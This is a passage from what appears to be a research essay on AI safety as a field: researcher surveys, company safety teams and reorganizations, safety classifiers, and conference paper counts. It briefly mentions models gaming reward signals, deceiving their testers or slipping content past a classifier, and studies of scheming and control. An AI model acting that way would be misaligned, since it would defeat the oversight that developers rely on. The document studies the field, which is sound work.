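| Gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance | not reported | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 and 263 people answered that question in those years, but a difference of that size is unlikely to be chance. Support barely changed over the next year, when ChatGPT was released, even though researchers brought forward their forecast for human-level machines by 13 years. Fewer of them saw a substantial chance of an extremely bad outcome. Most of the growth in safety papers came after ChatGPT's release, by which time most of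 the measured change in opinion had already happened.

The flat results from 2022 to 2023 may hide a change in opinion. Grace and colleagues asked whether society should prioritize safety research more than it currently did. Governments and companies were giving safety research much more attention by late 2023, so a researcher who gave the same answer in both years may have wanted it to have a higher priority the second time.

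Critics doubt that these numbers represent the profession. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions assume the outlook of people who already fear an AI apocalypse.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses a related worry, that frightened researchers were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 15% of the people contacted took part. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is good evidence that an excess of worried respondents did not raise the median. It is weaker evidence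 against Dietterich's complaint, since a person who has never considered a risk may write down 5% simply because someone asked for a number.

Researchers looked much less worried when a group at University College London surveyed them without asking for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 4,260 authors of AI papers, collected in June and July 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written replies by hand. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, while 4% named alignment and control and about 3% named existential risk. On a separate question, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

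O'Donovan and colleagues use the 3% to argue that extinction gets too much attention. The figure does show that extinction was rarely researchers' first concern. But it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. Comparing the 3% with the earlier 38% doesn't show that fear declined, either. Karanam, who coded most of the replies, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since more people mentioned the control or alignment of advanced AI.

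The response rate was low here too. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they analyzed came from about 4% of the people they emailed.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, drew partly on 42 of Gates's interview transcripts. He used a language model to extract the main objections and turned them into statements for 111 AI experts to rate. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about. If everyone rated every statement, at least a fifth thought both that researchers should be concerned about the risks and that the risks were overstated.

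Awareness of alignment has probably risen more than fear. In Gates's sample, 41% had heard of alignment, whereas about 70% of the academics in Field's sample knew at least a little about it. The comparison is rough because only a tenth of the people Field invited responded, and those who knew the subject may have been more likely to respond. Fewer of the academics knew about more specialized ideas. About 63% had never heard of scalable oversight or knew only the name, although it was by then a standard topic at the AI companies.

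None of these surveys collected answers after early 2025, so they cannot show how researchers reacted to the progress since then.

### Why agreement may not change research

Many researchers evidently agree that AI carries serious risks but do not plan to study them. Grace and colleagues came close to measuring this gap by giving survey respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

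Those answers are consistent. A problem can be important and still give a doctoral student nothing specific to start on, and an unusually hard problem is risky for someone who needs publications. Gates's interviewees gave much the same explanation when they asked for a specific question or an incentive. A computer vision researcher may also believe that society should fund more safety research but that other people are better qualified to do it. Even if safety's share of research tripled from a low level, most researchers would not have to change what they work on.

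A less charitable explanation is that respondents give up nothing by ticking a box in favor of more safety research, and the question leaves out what society should do less of. Both explanations predict the same survey results, so more surveys of the same kind will not settle which is right.

Researchers could settle more of the question by following the same people over time, recording each person's beliefs and intentions and comparing their papers from the years before and after. They would need to code topic, method and stated purpose separately, so that relabeling existing work did not count as a move.

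A study of what causes researchers to move would also need a comparison group. Its organizers could offer a concrete alignment question and a small grant to a randomly chosen half of the sample. Suppose 2% of researchers would take up a safety topic within three years without the offer, and the offer raised this to 5%. The study would need nearly 600 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than the 97 people Gates interviewed.

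Gates's interviewees would still be a useful place to start, because they have now published more than four years of later papers. Most of the public transcripts are anonymous, but two people let Gates publish theirs under their names. One of them was David Duvenaud, who went to Anthropic about 15 months later. One case is not enough to tell whether the interview influenced his move.

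## Staffing records and publications of the AI companies

The AI companies know which of their engineers have moved from capabilities research into safety, but outsiders mostly do not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish no regular figures for the size of their safety teams, or for how many members used to train models or build products. Outsiders rely on announcements, job titles, farewell posts and leaks, which show when someone has changed employer or team. The companies' papers are better evidence of what the research is about and its stated purpose, but they cover only work the companies chose to release.

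### The work of company safety teams

Alignment researchers at these companies develop and test training methods. Evaluation teams test whether a new model can do dangerous things, such as helping someone break into a computer network. Safeguards teams build systems that detect and block misuse of released models. Interpretability researchers look for problems that a model's behavior doesn't reveal.

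Much of this would be familiar to someone who has spent years making models more capable. Researchers usually have to test an alignment method in a training run, which may occupy many chips for days, and a small fault can ruin the run. Many researchers use reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. It can teach a model to write working code or refuse dangerous requests, but in both cases the model may find a way to score well without doing the task. Evaluations and ordinary training both need data pipelines, the software that collects, cleans and stores examples.

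According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, the most sought-after AI researchers offer judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments. The experience is useful on a safety team from the first day, but the judgment may not be, because someone who can guess which change will make a model better at mathematics has had no practice guessing how a model might deceive its testers.

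### Building a classifier that screens answers

Before a company's engineers can train a classifier to block chatbot answers that would help someone make a biological weapon, somebody has to decide what counts as help. A textbook account of how a virus enters a cell is harmless, but advice on why a particular attempt to grow the virus failed might not be. Deciding this requires biologists and people who have thought about where an attacker would get stuck.

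The team then needs thousands of labeled examples. Few real ones exist, so another language model writes most of them. Producing text in bulk and removing duplicates is ordinary data engineering, but someone still has to choose what the model should write. If every dangerous example answers a blunt question in English, the classifier will learn to spot those answers and may miss an attacker who uses code words or spreads the request over a dozen innocent-looking questions.

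Training is the most routine step. Engineers fine-tune a small language model to predict the labels, much as NLP researchers did with BERT.

The classifier now gives every answer a score, and the team must choose the score above which the system blocks an answer. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, of which 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, are dangerous. At one setting, the classifier catches 95% of the dangerous answers and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 950 dangerous answers and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the blocked answers are dangerous. Anyone who has built a spam filter knows this arithmetic, and also knows roughly how much harm each kind of mistake does. Nobody has good data on the harm from letting through the one answer that a competent attacker needed.

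The classifier also has to process text as fast as the chatbot produces it, because users start reading an answer before it is complete. This is a large-scale infrastructure problem, and engineers from product teams are probably better at solving it than most safety researchers.

Testing the classifier takes more than the usual method of holding back some of the labeled examples and seeing how many it gets right. A classifier that gets 99% of them right might still fail against the first person who tries to get around it, because attackers adapt to whatever the system blocks. The company therefore needs people to attack the classifier, and engineers to retrain it on the attacks that work. The job is harder if the team is also worried that the chatbot itself might try to get something past the classifier.

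Experienced engineers with no safety background could work most of the hours on this project. It could still fail because of a few decisions, mostly at the beginning and the end, that depend on a view of what could go wrong.

### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI founded a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI described this as "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and told people who had succeeded in machine learning but never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!"

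The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and run it on a vast amount of computing power. To train it, the team would use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, a form of scalable oversight. It would also study how a model trained on tasks that people can check behaves on tasks that they can't. The team would use automated searches to find bad behavior and signs of problems inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and test whether its methods detected them. Most of this work requires people who can run large experiments. Training misaligned models is less familiar work, since capabilities researchers rarely try to give a model a particular flaw.

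The new team took in OpenAI's existing alignment team and researchers from elsewhere in the company, but OpenAI did not say how many came from each. Jan Leike, who was already head of alignment, led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. Sutskever had made his career in capabilities research and now made alignment "his core research focus" while staying at OpenAI.

OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Because the company kept buying more, the team's share of the total would have shrunk every year.

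OpenAI's long-term safety team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account to Fortune (2024), saying the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had asked for people who were good at large experiments but apparently did not let them run enough, and one source said the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

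More people left OpenAI over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's estimate, and it doesn't separate people who came from capabilities work from those who had always worked on safety. Not everyone who left OpenAI left the field; Leike, for example, went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic.

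### John Schulman and three other leaders

John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He had helped lead post-training, the stage at which developers turn a system that predicts text into something like ChatGPT. CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To ‘Gain New Perspectives’* reports that he was also OpenAI's head of alignment science. Schulman said he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work.

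Schulman also wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed" to investing in alignment research, which is hard to reconcile with what Leike had written three months earlier. Both men had reasons to describe the company as they did, since Leike was leaving in protest and Schulman was leaving a company he had helped found. The reports about computing power favor Leike's account.

Schulman left Anthropic after five months. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, reports that he joined a new company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, and that the company had not yet announced a clear product direction. Schulman did not explain the move to Goldman. He had already been responsible for alignment research at OpenAI, and leaving Anthropic didn't necessarily mean he would stop working on alignment.

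Dave Orr is a clearer case of an engineering leader who came to run safety work. His biography on Stanford Law School's *David Orr* page covers startups, internet search and software that interprets human language. The page lists his title as director of engineering for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, but the text describes him as a product manager, so it probably predates the title. The page is good evidence that he changed teams, but it doesn't date the move or describe what his engineers built.

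Anca Dragan took up alignment long before moving to DeepMind's safety team, though employers alone might make this look like a similar case. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group*, a brief summary of a press report from early 2024, describes Dragan as formerly of the self-driving car company Waymo and as the leader of DeepMind's new safety and alignment organization. Dragan also ran a safety lab at Berkeley and had been writing papers with Stuart Russell since 2016 on topics such as whether a machine would let people switch it off.

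Joaquin Quiñonero Candela moved out of safety work. He had been head of preparedness at OpenAI, in charge of assessing whether its models posed catastrophic risks. In 2025 he gave up management and became, in his own description, an intern on a team working on healthcare applications.

### Transfers and reorganizations in 2025 and 2026

Many of the moves that reached the press in 2025 and 2026, including Carlini's, were from one safety job to another. Andrea Vallone left a safety post at OpenAI in January 2026 for Anthropic's alignment team, where, The Decoder reported, Vallone would report to Leike. OpenAI hired its next head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. Such moves add nobody to the field. Reporters also notice leaders far more often than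 ordinary engineers, so a steady flow of engineers from product teams into safety teams could go unreported.

Some safety leaders had never been capabilities researchers at their companies. Johannes Heidecke ran OpenAI's safety systems from 2024 until July 2026. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

When Heidecke left, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese. She had been head of alignment and a vice president of research, and she became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). In a memo that WIRED obtained, Chen told staff that the company was training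 models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded one of its safety teams, the preparedness team. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) makes the disagreement look smaller than the headlines did. Both sides accept that separate senior people now handle biological and cyber risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job. Who they report to may greatly affect whether anyone delays a dangerous release, but the reorganization is not evidence that any researcher changed topic or method.

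In April 2024, Google moved its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind to "be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as quoted in Fox Business's *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported in August 2026 that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy.

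Members of the team feared that they would lose their independence and access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google denied that the change would affect its safety programs. The figure of 90 is a rare published headcount, but it covers only one team and doesn't show how many of the 90 had worked on capabilities.

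### What the companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a short analysis from January 2026, tried to measure safety's share of each company's research output over time. It covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind. A language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety.

The trends did not match the companies' reputations. Anthropic's share was clearly falling, although many people regard it as the most safety-minded of the three. OpenAI's share was rising, and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. The author suggested that Anthropic's reputation rested mostly on its work from around 2023, but also that its share might have fallen simply because its capabilities staff had begun to publish more.

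The Anthropic count also left out the company's separate website for alignment research. That site carries many posts that don't appear on the main one, including work on lie detection and on training data that passes hidden traits from one model to another. Anthropic's safety share may have fallen partly because its safety researchers were publishing elsewhere. DeepMind's many publications in biology and other sciences lower its safety share without any change in its safety work.

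*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that also covers universities. It looks at papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. A language model picked out 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability", a broad category that includes policy research and problems with products already in use. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit for only its share of the authors.

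By this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did nearly all of the widely cited work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, where Strauss and colleagues see the greatest risks from products in use.

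Strauss and colleagues also found that the companies were far ahead in citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. The true lead is probably larger, because the database lacked the main record of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations.

Publications show research topics but not the researchers' careers. A rise in alignment papers could come from capabilities researchers who switched to alignment, or from new graduates who had never worked on anything else.

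### Work that never becomes a paper

Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in their collection on moderation and filtering, the kind of work a classifier team does. They treat this as a gap in research. However, the companies widely use such filters, so someone is building them, and part of the gap must come from companies not publishing this work.

A company might keep safety work to itself for several reasons. A detailed description of a filter helps people who want to get past it, and competitors could copy a good method. Much of the work, such as making a classifier 30% faster, is also too ordinary to publish. And a company may not want to publicize faults in its own product. Strauss and colleagues also found a particularly steep fall in DeepMind's published output between 2023 and 2024, which fits Carlini's complaints about getting papers approved there. They suggest competition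 and DeepMind's growing responsibility for Gemini as possible causes.

The counts by Strauss and colleagues exclude system cards, the long documents that companies publish with each major model to describe the tests they ran for dangerous abilities. An evaluation team could therefore spend most of a year on system cards and hardly appear in the data.

Published papers therefore understate how much safety work a company does, but they may well overstate safety's share of the company's research, because companies guard their capabilities work even more closely. Suppose a company has 100 safety projects and 900 capabilities projects, and publishes half of the safety projects and 5% of the capabilities projects. Safety then accounts for 50 of its 95 papers but only a tenth of its projects. If the company became more secretive about capabilities, safety's share of its papers would rise without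 anyone changing jobs. The gap between 16% and 12% is small enough that such secrecy could explain all of it.

### Safety at scale, or more reliable products

One view is that the engineers made safety research practical. The best evidence is the work that company safety teams now do. A classifier that protects a chatbot with millions of users needs people who can run software at that scale, and few alignment researchers of the 2010s had done that. Schulman led both post-training and alignment research at the same company, which suggests that the skills overlap closely. Preference training, which began partly as safety research, reached the public because OpenAI could build it into a product. The companies' lead in citations also suggests that other researchers found their safety work useful, though a paper from a famous company with a famous model will attract citations anyway.

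A less flattering view is that product-minded staff turned safety into quality control. Some evidence supports this. Strauss and colleagues counted 24 company papers and 28 university papers on accuracy, meaning problems such as invented facts and coding errors. The companies published less than half as many papers overall, so accuracy made up about twice as large a share of their output as of the universities' (1.6% against 0.8%). Paying customers notice accuracy problems. The early aims of Dragan's organization at DeepMind included preventing bad medical advice, which matters both to the patient and to the company that sells the chatbot.

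The rest of the data fits this view less well. A company that cared only about reliable products would presumably also study how its chatbot handles medical questions, but the five companies published nine papers on medicine, compared with 53 from the universities. Strauss and colleagues explain the pattern by combining commercial incentives with an ideology centered on human extinction. Commercial incentives explain the interest in making models more useful, and fear of extinction explains the interest in what a model might do by itself. Both may be true, but two motives that favor different topics can explain almost any mix of papers, so the publication data is a weak test of the theory.

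The newcomers were also probably not the ones who pulled safety work toward products. Sutskever, probably the most prominent capabilities researcher to take up alignment, chose to work on controlling machines that did not yet exist, a problem with no obvious customers. His Superalignment team lacked computing power, which other people at OpenAI allocated. In 2026, after the team had ended, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that internal projects at OpenAI were still struggling to compete with ChatGPT for computing resources. A safety researcher who had never trained a commercial model would have faced the same shortage.

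## Counts of safety researchers and conference papers

Company records leave out universities, nonprofits and government institutes, so they cannot show how much safety research has grown overall. Overall growth can be estimated by counting the people who work at known safety organizations or the safety papers at conferences, but the two counts give very different rates. From 2022 to 2025 the number of people roughly doubled, while safety papers at three large machine-learning conferences rose from 48 to 744. Either the few hundred people at these organizations each published far more papers, or most of the new papers came from researchers elsewhere.

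### The workforce estimate

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers did technical AI safety work in 2025, and another 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022, the same author estimated 300 technical workers and 100 others.

The author used an AI search tool to find organizations, then visited their websites to judge how many people did safety work there. The technical list has 70 entries and 645 people, 620 at organizations that were still active. The largest entry is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people. Many of the numbers are informed guesses, and some are wrong. The nonprofit Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Bowman's group at NYU is listed as having closed in 2024, though the university still named him as one of its leaders two years later.

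The figures for the AI companies are low, with 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The author meant to count only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, which excludes engineers who spend a few months on a safety problem and then return to product work. The OpenAI figure is close to Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 people there still worked on AGI safety in August 2024.

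The doubling since 2022 is less certain than it looks. The 2022 total included about 80 people the author found by going through recent contributors to the Alignment Forum, and the 2025 list has no such entry, but the 2025 search also found organizations that the first had missed. There was still real growth, because about 240 of the people on the 2025 list work at organizations founded after 2022.

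The estimate's figures for earlier years are much less reliable. The author assumed that every organization had always been its present size, and so counted DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, when the company began. This method gives 108 technical workers in 2016, whereas the author's earlier model put the number below 50. The published growth rate of 21% a year therefore depends heavily on when organizations started and is weak evidence of when people joined them.

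The list's most serious gap in covering mainstream entrants is at universities. It includes some 15 university groups with about 130 people, but only groups known for safety. An academic who works on technical safety objected in the comments that the post really estimates "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". The author agreed, and gave the example of an uncounted person who thinks of themselves as a language-model researcher and divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The academic added that some researchers work almost entirely on safety without using the label, and suggested looking at Chinese institutes, which barely feature among the technical groups.

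The estimate is therefore evidence about employers. If a professor who studies robustness switches a ten-person lab to language-model safety, the estimate stays the same unless the author hears about the lab. If that happens, the author adds all ten people at once, backdated to the year the author thinks the group began.

Conference records give some idea of how many people this leaves out. Roytburg and Miller, using their broad definition and papers from 12 conferences, found 9,634 authors between 2020 and 2025 whose papers in the collection were all about safety. Another 3,792 had a mixture of safety and ethics. Only 1,233 of the 9,634 had written more than one of these papers. A single paper is poor evidence of a move into safety, since the author may be a student who ran one experiment for a friend. But it is too early to rule out the other 8,401, because many of them must have published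 their first safety paper in the last year or two of the data and had no time to finish another.

### Safety papers at three conferences

The figures for the rise in safety's share of papers, from 0.3% to 8.3%, come from a public tracker of three conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It covers all 55,794 papers the conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. Its makers used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class, which is close to the narrow definition, contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total. The makers also used the model to assign each safety paper one of 17 subjects and a score for how central safety was to it.

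| Year | Safety papers | Safety's share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The conferences grew more than fourfold over the period, but that explains little of the increase in safety papers. If safety had kept its 2019 share, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. Three quarters of the safety papers are from 2025 and 2026.

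The sharpest change came in 2024, when the number of safety papers more than tripled. That was the first year in which nearly all the papers were written after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT may have drawn people into the field. But the increase may also have come from people who were already interested in safety, because by 2024 anyone could download a capable chatbot and run experiments on it, which made a safety paper much easier to write.

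The tracker shows that the conferences' mix of topics changed, but not that any individual researcher changed topics. It also can't fully separate a paper's topic from its stated purpose, because the model read only titles and abstracts.

### Papers with no link to a safety organization

The tracker's makers also compiled a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, and searched for those names on the first page and in the acknowledgments of each safety paper to learn who had produced or supported it. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention.

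In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to an organization or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, excluding 45 papers whose full text the search could not retrieve. The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56% to 16%. Papers with no link that the search could find accounted for 800 of the 945-paper increase in the yearly total, or 85%.

This is the best evidence that most of the growth came from outside the organizations in the workforce estimate. The 2019 share is imprecise because it is based on nine papers. But even if only three of the nine had been linked to those organizations, it would have been 33%, still twice the 2026 share.

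The 150 is also a lower bound, because the list is incomplete and the search covered only the beginning of the acknowledgments, so it would miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. The makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise 150 only to about 167. The search would have had to miss more than two thirds of the real links for half of the 2026 papers to have had one, which seems unlikely. However, the list may well be less complete for recent years because so many safety organizations are new.

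The list also includes AI companies and Mila, a large institute in Montreal that does many kinds of AI research, so the number of links is higher than it would be if the list contained only dedicated safety organizations. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the safety papers over the whole period, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. MATS, a dedicated safety organization, led 48 papers, more than any other group. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy was thanked in the most papers, with 120 compared with 10 for the next.

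However, a paper without a link is not necessarily the work of a mainstream entrant, because its author may never have changed topic. The first author could be a doctoral student who started in 2024 and has published only on safety, or someone who has worked on alignment for a decade in an ordinary computer science department, paid by a government grant.

The linked papers are misleading in the opposite way. Any paper that Carlini or Bowman publishes from Anthropic counts as linked, although both became known for their work in mainstream machine learning. Entrants must have written some of both the linked and unlinked papers, but the tracker's data do not show how many entrants are in either group.

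### Subjects at ten conferences

A second count, by Silva and Oduro, covers 69,290 papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover NLP and three cover AI ethics. In a first, deliberately generous reading, a language model picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. A second reading, with longer instructions, confirmed 2,182. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%.

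The mix of subjects changed a great deal. The numbers of papers below follow from the published shares, and those for 2025 are approximate.

| Subject of safety papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (417) |
| Attacking, defending, constraining or testing models | 18% (6) | 60% (770) |
| Theory of idealized agents | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (8) |
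| Everything else, including scalable oversight and policy | 9% (3) | 7% (90) |

Interpretability's output grew more than twentyfold, but its share fell by more than 20 percentage points because other subjects grew faster, especially attacks on language models and ways of training or guarding them against misuse.

The 2020 column is unreliable because one paper changes a share by three percentage points. The tracker's early figures also differ, with adversarial robustness as the largest subject from 2020 to 2022 and interpretability overtaking it only in 2023. One likely reason is that Silva and Oduro included NLP conferences, where many researchers in 2020 were studying the inner workings of models like BERT. Such papers can count as safety under their rules, so some of the 19 early interpretability papers may have come from people with no particular interest in AI safety.

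The growth in attacks and defenses is what one would expect if robustness and language researchers were bringing skills they already had. But the counting rules also contribute to it. Attacks on image classifiers don't count as safety, so a lab that attacks image classifiers enters the count when it switches to chatbots. Its topic has really changed, but the change may reflect what everyone in machine learning was studying by 2024 more than a new concern with safety. Yearly figures for the reliability class would help, because if reliability papers had leveled off just as safety papers took off, it would suggest that reliability work had turned into safety work.

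Over the six years, interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training made up 72% of safety papers. Very few papers covered the subjects that most concern people who fear losing control of AI. Silva and Oduro found 14 on scheming and deception, meaning models that hide their aims, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on control, which tries to keep a model from doing harm even if it is working against its operators, and one on biological risk. That is 28 papers out of 2,182, or 1.3%. The tracker has 101 out of 2,328 on the same four subjects, or 4.3%. Part of the difference is that the tracker includes 2026, but it also has five times as many papers on dangerous capabilities, so the boundaries of these small categories must be fairly loose.

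Silva and Oduro find this surprising in a community whose central belief is that AI could cause a catastrophe. The counts overstate the gap, however. Each paper gets only one main subject, so a study of deception that examines a model's internals may well count as interpretability. Neither count covers preprints, workshops or company reports, and the companies publish most of their tests for dangerous capabilities in system cards.

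Even so, the pattern fits a field that grew mainly by attracting outsiders. A robustness researcher can attack a chatbot without having a view on whether chatbots will one day deceive their makers, but research on control makes little sense to someone who does not take that possibility seriously. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed did not take it seriously.

### Evidence and stated harms

Silva and Oduro also recorded what kinds of evidence the abstracts described. A paper could have several.

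| Kind of evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Systems already in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Examination of the model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |

An automated metric is a score that a computer can calculate by itself, such as the percentage of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Such scores are standard in machine learning, and a newcomer from NLP or robustness would use them by default. They also suit conferences where authors must compare a new method with many older ones.

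People are supposed to be central to scalable oversight, but at least three quarters of the collection's 113 papers on it must lack a human study, since only about 24 safety papers of any kind include one. Many presumably used a weaker AI model in place of a person. This is cheap and quick, but the results may not carry over to people, because a weak model and a tired human reviewer probably make different mistakes.

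The published figures cover all six years together and offer no comparison with machine learning in general, so they don't show that the newcomers caused the scarcity of studies with human participants. The theorists of the 2010s rarely ran such studies either. The model also read only abstracts, so it missed any human evaluation mentioned only in the body of a paper. The table is good evidence of which methods safety papers use, but it doesn't show that anyone changed method.

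Silva and Oduro also found that 37% of safety papers' abstracts mentioned no harm in terms of either safety or ethics, and that only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups. Among interpretability papers, only 2% mentioned harm to people or social groups. Across all safety papers, the share that did so rose only slightly as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25. One might expect a larger rise if thousands of newcomers had been adding a sentence about dangers to the public to their old research. This is weak evidence, though, because a sentence about alignment or catastrophic risk would not have counted as harm to people.

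### Why the two counts agree

The two counts match closely for the years they both cover. Silva and Oduro put safety's share of papers at 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, and the tracker's figures are 1.5%, 4.2% and 6.1%. The counts have too much in common for one to confirm the other.

The tracker's three conferences supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's collection, so the two studies cover many of the same papers. Both sort papers into the same four broad classes and use nearly identical lists of safety subjects, including rare ones such as the welfare of AI systems. They also used DeepSeek models one version apart. If the shared definition counts too much interpretability work as safety, for example, or if DeepSeek's models tend to interpret the word "alignment" in a particular way, both counts will be wrong by about the same amount.

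Silva and Oduro repeated their classification on a sample of papers using Gemma, a model from Google. Its decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research matched DeepSeek's in 98% of cases, after weighting the sample to represent the whole collection. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one company's model distorted the results. It does not test the definition of safety or ethics research, because both models used the same instructions.

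*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* provides a more independent count. Its author started with about 350 known safety papers, gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude read those that were clearly about safety. The resulting database of close to 4,000 papers supports the general scale of the other counts, since it includes work that never appeared at a conference. It doesn't test their growth rates, because the author published no yearly figures and says the collection favors recent work and papers similar to the first 350.

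The citation rule also makes this database easy to enter, because a researcher who adds three safety references to an otherwise unchanged introduction becomes a candidate. Claude's reading should remove the most obvious cases. The author, a former financial trader new to the field, thought that most of the papers were not substantive and that academics had written the vast majority to advance their careers. That is one reader's impression, unsupported by measurement, and papers written for career reasons can still be useful.

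### Growth under a broad definition

Counts that use a much broader definition show slower growth. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, trained a model to search hundreds of millions of academic articles for anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number grew by 312%, or roughly fourfold. In the tracker, safety papers grew elevenfold from 2019 to 2023, and their sharpest rise came after 2023.

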